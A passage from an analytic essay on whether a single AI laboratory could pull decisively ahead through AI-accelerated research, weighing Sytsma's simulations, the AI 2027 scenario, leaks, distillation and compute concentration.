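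Sytsma ran 4,000 combinations of parameters. In a summary also titled *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma reports that between 40 and 60 per cent of the runs led to a hundredfold gap in income that was still widening. In 96 per cent of those cases, better AI was speeding up the development of better AI. The median time to reach that gap through an intelligence explosion was about ten years, though some runs took only three. The percentages depend on the ranges from which Sytsma drew the parameters, so they are not probabilities. But the runs show that an initial lead can grow without limit under a wide range of assumptions, even when diffusion helps others catch up.

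### One dominant laboratory or several

People who expect several laboratories to stay level can point to how easily researchers carry secrets between them. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's staff still go to parties and share homes with employees of other AI companies in May 2027, and many of the company's secrets are simple enough to pass on in conversation. The record so far also looks competitive, since the lead among the top laboratories changes hands often. A Fudan University summary of Stanford's 2026 AI Index puts the best American and Chinese models only about 2.7 per cent apart in performance. (A difference in scores doesn't convert neatly into months, and Chinese models have usually trailed by several.)

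On this view, acceleration need not stop followers from catching up. All the strong laboratories will have AI systems doing research, so they will all speed up. Each leak will also help followers more, because it will contain more progress.

The best reply is that leaks may dwindle just as the leader accelerates. Most leaks come through people, and a laboratory whose AI does the research can restrict its secrets to a few employees, as in Dean's forecast. It can also keep its best model for its own use, as OpenBrain does, so that rivals can't study or distil it. φ would then fall while λ rose. But Dean thinks that even a closely watched group of 200 could well include a spy, and one spy who could read the AI's summary of its findings might pass on more than dozens of engineers would through gossip.

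The opposite view is that AI will produce so many insights, and the leader will apply them so quickly, that no follower can absorb them. Suppose a follower needs three months to put a leaked method to use. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain is making a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week by September 2027, so the follower's method would be 13 years out of date, at the ordinary pace of research, by the time it was in use. The leader avoids this delay because its AI researchers can share a discovery with every copy of themselves, whereas a human organisation relies on gatekeepers and shared language. Later insights may also depend on earlier ones that never leaked.

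However, a follower needs to absorb only the latest useful insights. Abramovitz's follower replaced its old machine with the newest design and skipped everything in between. If a few large ideas like the transformer account for most of the leader's advantage, one good leak could make up for years of missed research. Skipping ahead won't help much if the advantage comes from thousands of small adjustments that work only together. Nobody knows whether AI researchers would mostly produce large ideas or small adjustments.

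A shortage of compute for experiments would also slow the leader down. Even in the scenario, a workforce equivalent to 50,000 of the best human coders, each working at 30 times human speed, speeds up algorithmic progress only fourfold. A rival with nearly as much compute might therefore stay close even if its AI researchers were somewhat worse, but a rival with a tenth of the compute would be much less likely to.

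The disagreement is largely about whether followers' ability to absorb insights will grow as fast as the leader's ability to produce them. The experiments with AI agents give some reason to doubt it, because even models that already knew of a better training method did not fully match its results. But those models were still improving quickly, and followers will have later models. As long as AI makes research only a few times faster, several laboratories with similar amounts of compute could plausibly stay close. At 25 times the ordinary pace, a small difference in their agents or in their access to leaks could separate them within weeks.

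Measuring the lead correctly matters a great deal to governments too. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese laboratories, argues that the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12 to 24 months by stopping distillation and the evasion of export controls. At the historical rate of progress, a lead of that length means technology three to nine times as good. If the frontier were growing twice as fast, the same lead would mean technology nine to 81 times as good.

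One laboratory could also come to dominate by acquiring more compute than its rivals, even if its methods leaked freely. In *AI 2027*, the American government considers seizing the trailing companies' data centres and giving them to OpenBrain, which would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's compute from 20 to 50 per cent. Compute could also become concentrated through the market, though more slowly. In 82 of Sytsma's 4,000 runs, the leader reached the hundredfold income gap without any intelligence explosion, nearly always by spending its AI income on more hardware than the follower could afford.
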